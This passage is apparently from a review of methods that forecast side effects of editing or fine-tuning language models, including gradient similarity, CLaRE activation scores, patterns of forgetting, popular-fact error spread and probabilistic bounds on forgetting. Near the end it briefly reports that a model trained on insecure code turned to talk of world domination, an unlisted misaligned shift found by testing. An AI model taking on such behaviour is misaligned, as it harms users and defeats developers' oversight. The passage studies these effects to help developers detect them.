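For knowledge editing, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed comparing gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for every weight, how fast the probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. For two facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, their measure is

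GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

If two facts have similar gradients, a small change to the weights that makes one answer more probable should also make the other more probable. Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, using the RippleEdits benchmark. Gradient similarity correlated at up to 0.85 with how well the edited models gave the answers that should follow from an edit. For example, a model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is Syrian should also say that he speaks Arabic.

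Gradient similarity may also help explain why edited models ignore the word "not", since a sentence and its negation had very similar gradients. Edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was.

But Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, so gradient similarity predicted the wanted ripple effects better than the side effects. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured how closely pretraining had linked facts in the weights. Stronger links correlated with more of the wanted changes for most editing methods, but correlated more weakly with the unwanted ones.

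Activations may predict side effects better. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) run the unedited model on two facts up to one middle layer, record the activations at the end of each subject's name, and compute the cosine similarity between them. This resembles the leak formula for ROME, in which more of an edit leaks to subjects whose keys are similar to the edited subject's.

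They tested this score, called CLaRE, on three models and five editing methods, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model. In each pair, they edited one fact and measured how much the model's predictions for the other shifted. The rank correlation between the score and the size of the shift was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of effect sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with typical pairs. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3, at 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88 for the same kind of shift. CLaRE gives a pair the same score in both directions, so it can't predict the sign of an effect when the sign differs between them. It also predicts only the size of a shift in probabilities, not whether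 the answer changes.

CLaRE needs only about 16 kilobytes per fact for Llama 3 8B, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient, so it can be used on a large scale. Baser and colleagues compared 11,427 facts with one another and found that, in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster of closely linked facts covered 397 subjects. A developer could use these scores to choose locality questions that an edit is likely to disturb, instead of random trivia.

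### Which facts fine-tuning will damage

In fine-tuning, similarity has been a worse predictor of side effects. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each version became at predicting about 140,000 passages from the original training data. In OLMo-1B, this forgetting had a correlation of at most 0.1 with the similarity between task and passage, whether measured by their text or their gradients.

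The forgetting still followed regular patterns, three of which explained more than 69% of the variation across tasks and passages. Jin and Ren measured the damage from a new task on 30 examples, found earlier tasks that had caused similar damage, and used those to forecast the damage to the other examples. Their predictions of which correct answers a model would lose scored 58 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed losses and false alarms. Random guessing scored 6.4.

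This forecast needs a model that has already had at least some of the new training, so it is more like a quick test than a prediction made in advance. The regularity was also weaker in the newer, more capable models. Three patterns explained over 88% of the variation in the Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in OLMo2.

A fact's popularity may help a developer predict side effects before training, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of 432,562 facts and called a fact popular if many others point to the same answer, such as "United States". They then used LoRA to teach four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, false replacements for selected facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They included 500 unrelated questions in the training data to limit the damage.

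Afterwards they retested facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. Across all four models, 36% of these answers had become wrong (range 21% to 52%). Answers about popular facts were more likely to become wrong in all four. Confusion between similar names explained little, since its correlation with errors was only 0.05.

The paper's title makes a different claim, that changing a popular fact damages more of the other facts. The evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. Even in Qwen3.5-9B, a later comparison with ten updates per group had a higher average error rate after changes to rare facts (85.1%) than after changes to popular ones (80.5%).

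Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model recalls popular facts through routes it also uses for many other facts. As evidence, they report that changing popular facts disturbed attention more than changing less popular ones when the model answered questions about directly linked facts. This held in all three models they examined, but results for more distant facts were mixed. They measure popularity only by how often an answer occurs, so they acknowledge that it may partly reflect the type of relation.

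Knowing which facts were vulnerable helped reduce side effects but did not make the update precise. In Qwen3.5-9B, an average of 79.8% of the retested answers became wrong after training. Penalising changes to the model's answers on 100 popular facts during training lowered this to 68.0%, while protecting 100 randomly chosen facts lowered it only to 74.7%.

### From a forecast to a guarantee

Even very accurate local measurements can fail to predict what a whole training run will do. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked each fact's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely alternative. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero. Their estimates of how small weight changes affect each margin had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes, but five predictions of forgetting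 based on those estimates failed.

The reason in Qwen3-0.6B was that forgetting a fact required a change to the weights about 18 times as large as the largest one Su and Zhang had checked. They also prove that measurements within a limited region can't determine what happens outside it, because two systems can behave identically inside it but differently outside. Gradient similarity has the same weakness, since it describes only the effects of small changes.

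They therefore calculated an upper limit on the chance of forgetting:

chance ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is how far the fact's margin stays above a danger line close to zero in a trial run of the training. V is an estimate of the variance from the random order of the examples, and c is the most that one training step can contribute. R measures how much the fact's sensitivity to weight changes varies during the run. The limit applies only if R is smaller than a. With a = 1 and V = c = 0.05, the limit is 0.6% if R is 0.2 and 44% if R is 0.7.

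Su and Zhang tested the limit in 112 conditions, which differed in model, data, learning rate and random seed. A simplified version that left out R failed in 14. The complete version held in all 112, but it provided a guarantee for fewer facts.

Of these methods, this comes closest to a guarantee, but a narrow one. The proof covers only a simplified linear version of the model, so the evidence that it works on real models is experimental. The developer also has to do a trial run, and the limit covers only facts the model retains after it. The training used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a more common training algorithm, effects were no longer proportional to the size of the change after about ten steps.

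A limit on the chance of forgetting one fact also doesn't cover a whole list. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 facts will be forgotten, a developer needs the limits for all the facts to add up to no more than 5%, an average of 0.005% each.

### Effects that nobody listed

Developers can't predict side effects just by inspecting a model, but they can find them by testing it. In Anthropic's experiment, steering a feature labelled as anti-abortion also changed answers about immigration. Nothing in the label suggested this, but a developer who steered the model and asked it about immigration would have found the effect.

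Such measurements are often practical. The researchers needed about 1,920 answers (96 prompts with 20 answers each) to measure one steering direction's effects on all 67 behaviours. A company planning a single change would learn more from this test than from a forecast. Forecasts are more useful when a developer has hundreds of possible changes to compare or thousands of answers to protect, because they help the developer decide what to test first. Persona vectors might similarly help screen training data for unwanted traits.

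All of these methods, however, require the developer to list what to check. The steering forecast needs a probe for each behaviour, while CLaRE and the limit on forgetting need a question for each fact. A developer who edits a fact about Tirana is unlikely to list a tendency to describe entertainers as political figures, and one who trains a model on insecure code has no obvious reason to ask about world domination. An unlisted behaviour may change along with listed ones, as many did when answers became more elaborate, but the developer can't rely on this.

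Pope and colleagues' method can find unlisted changes because it compares free text from the original and altered models. It works only after the change, though a developer can run it on a private copy before release. Its findings still depend on the prompts, as they did with the model trained to forget Harry Potter.
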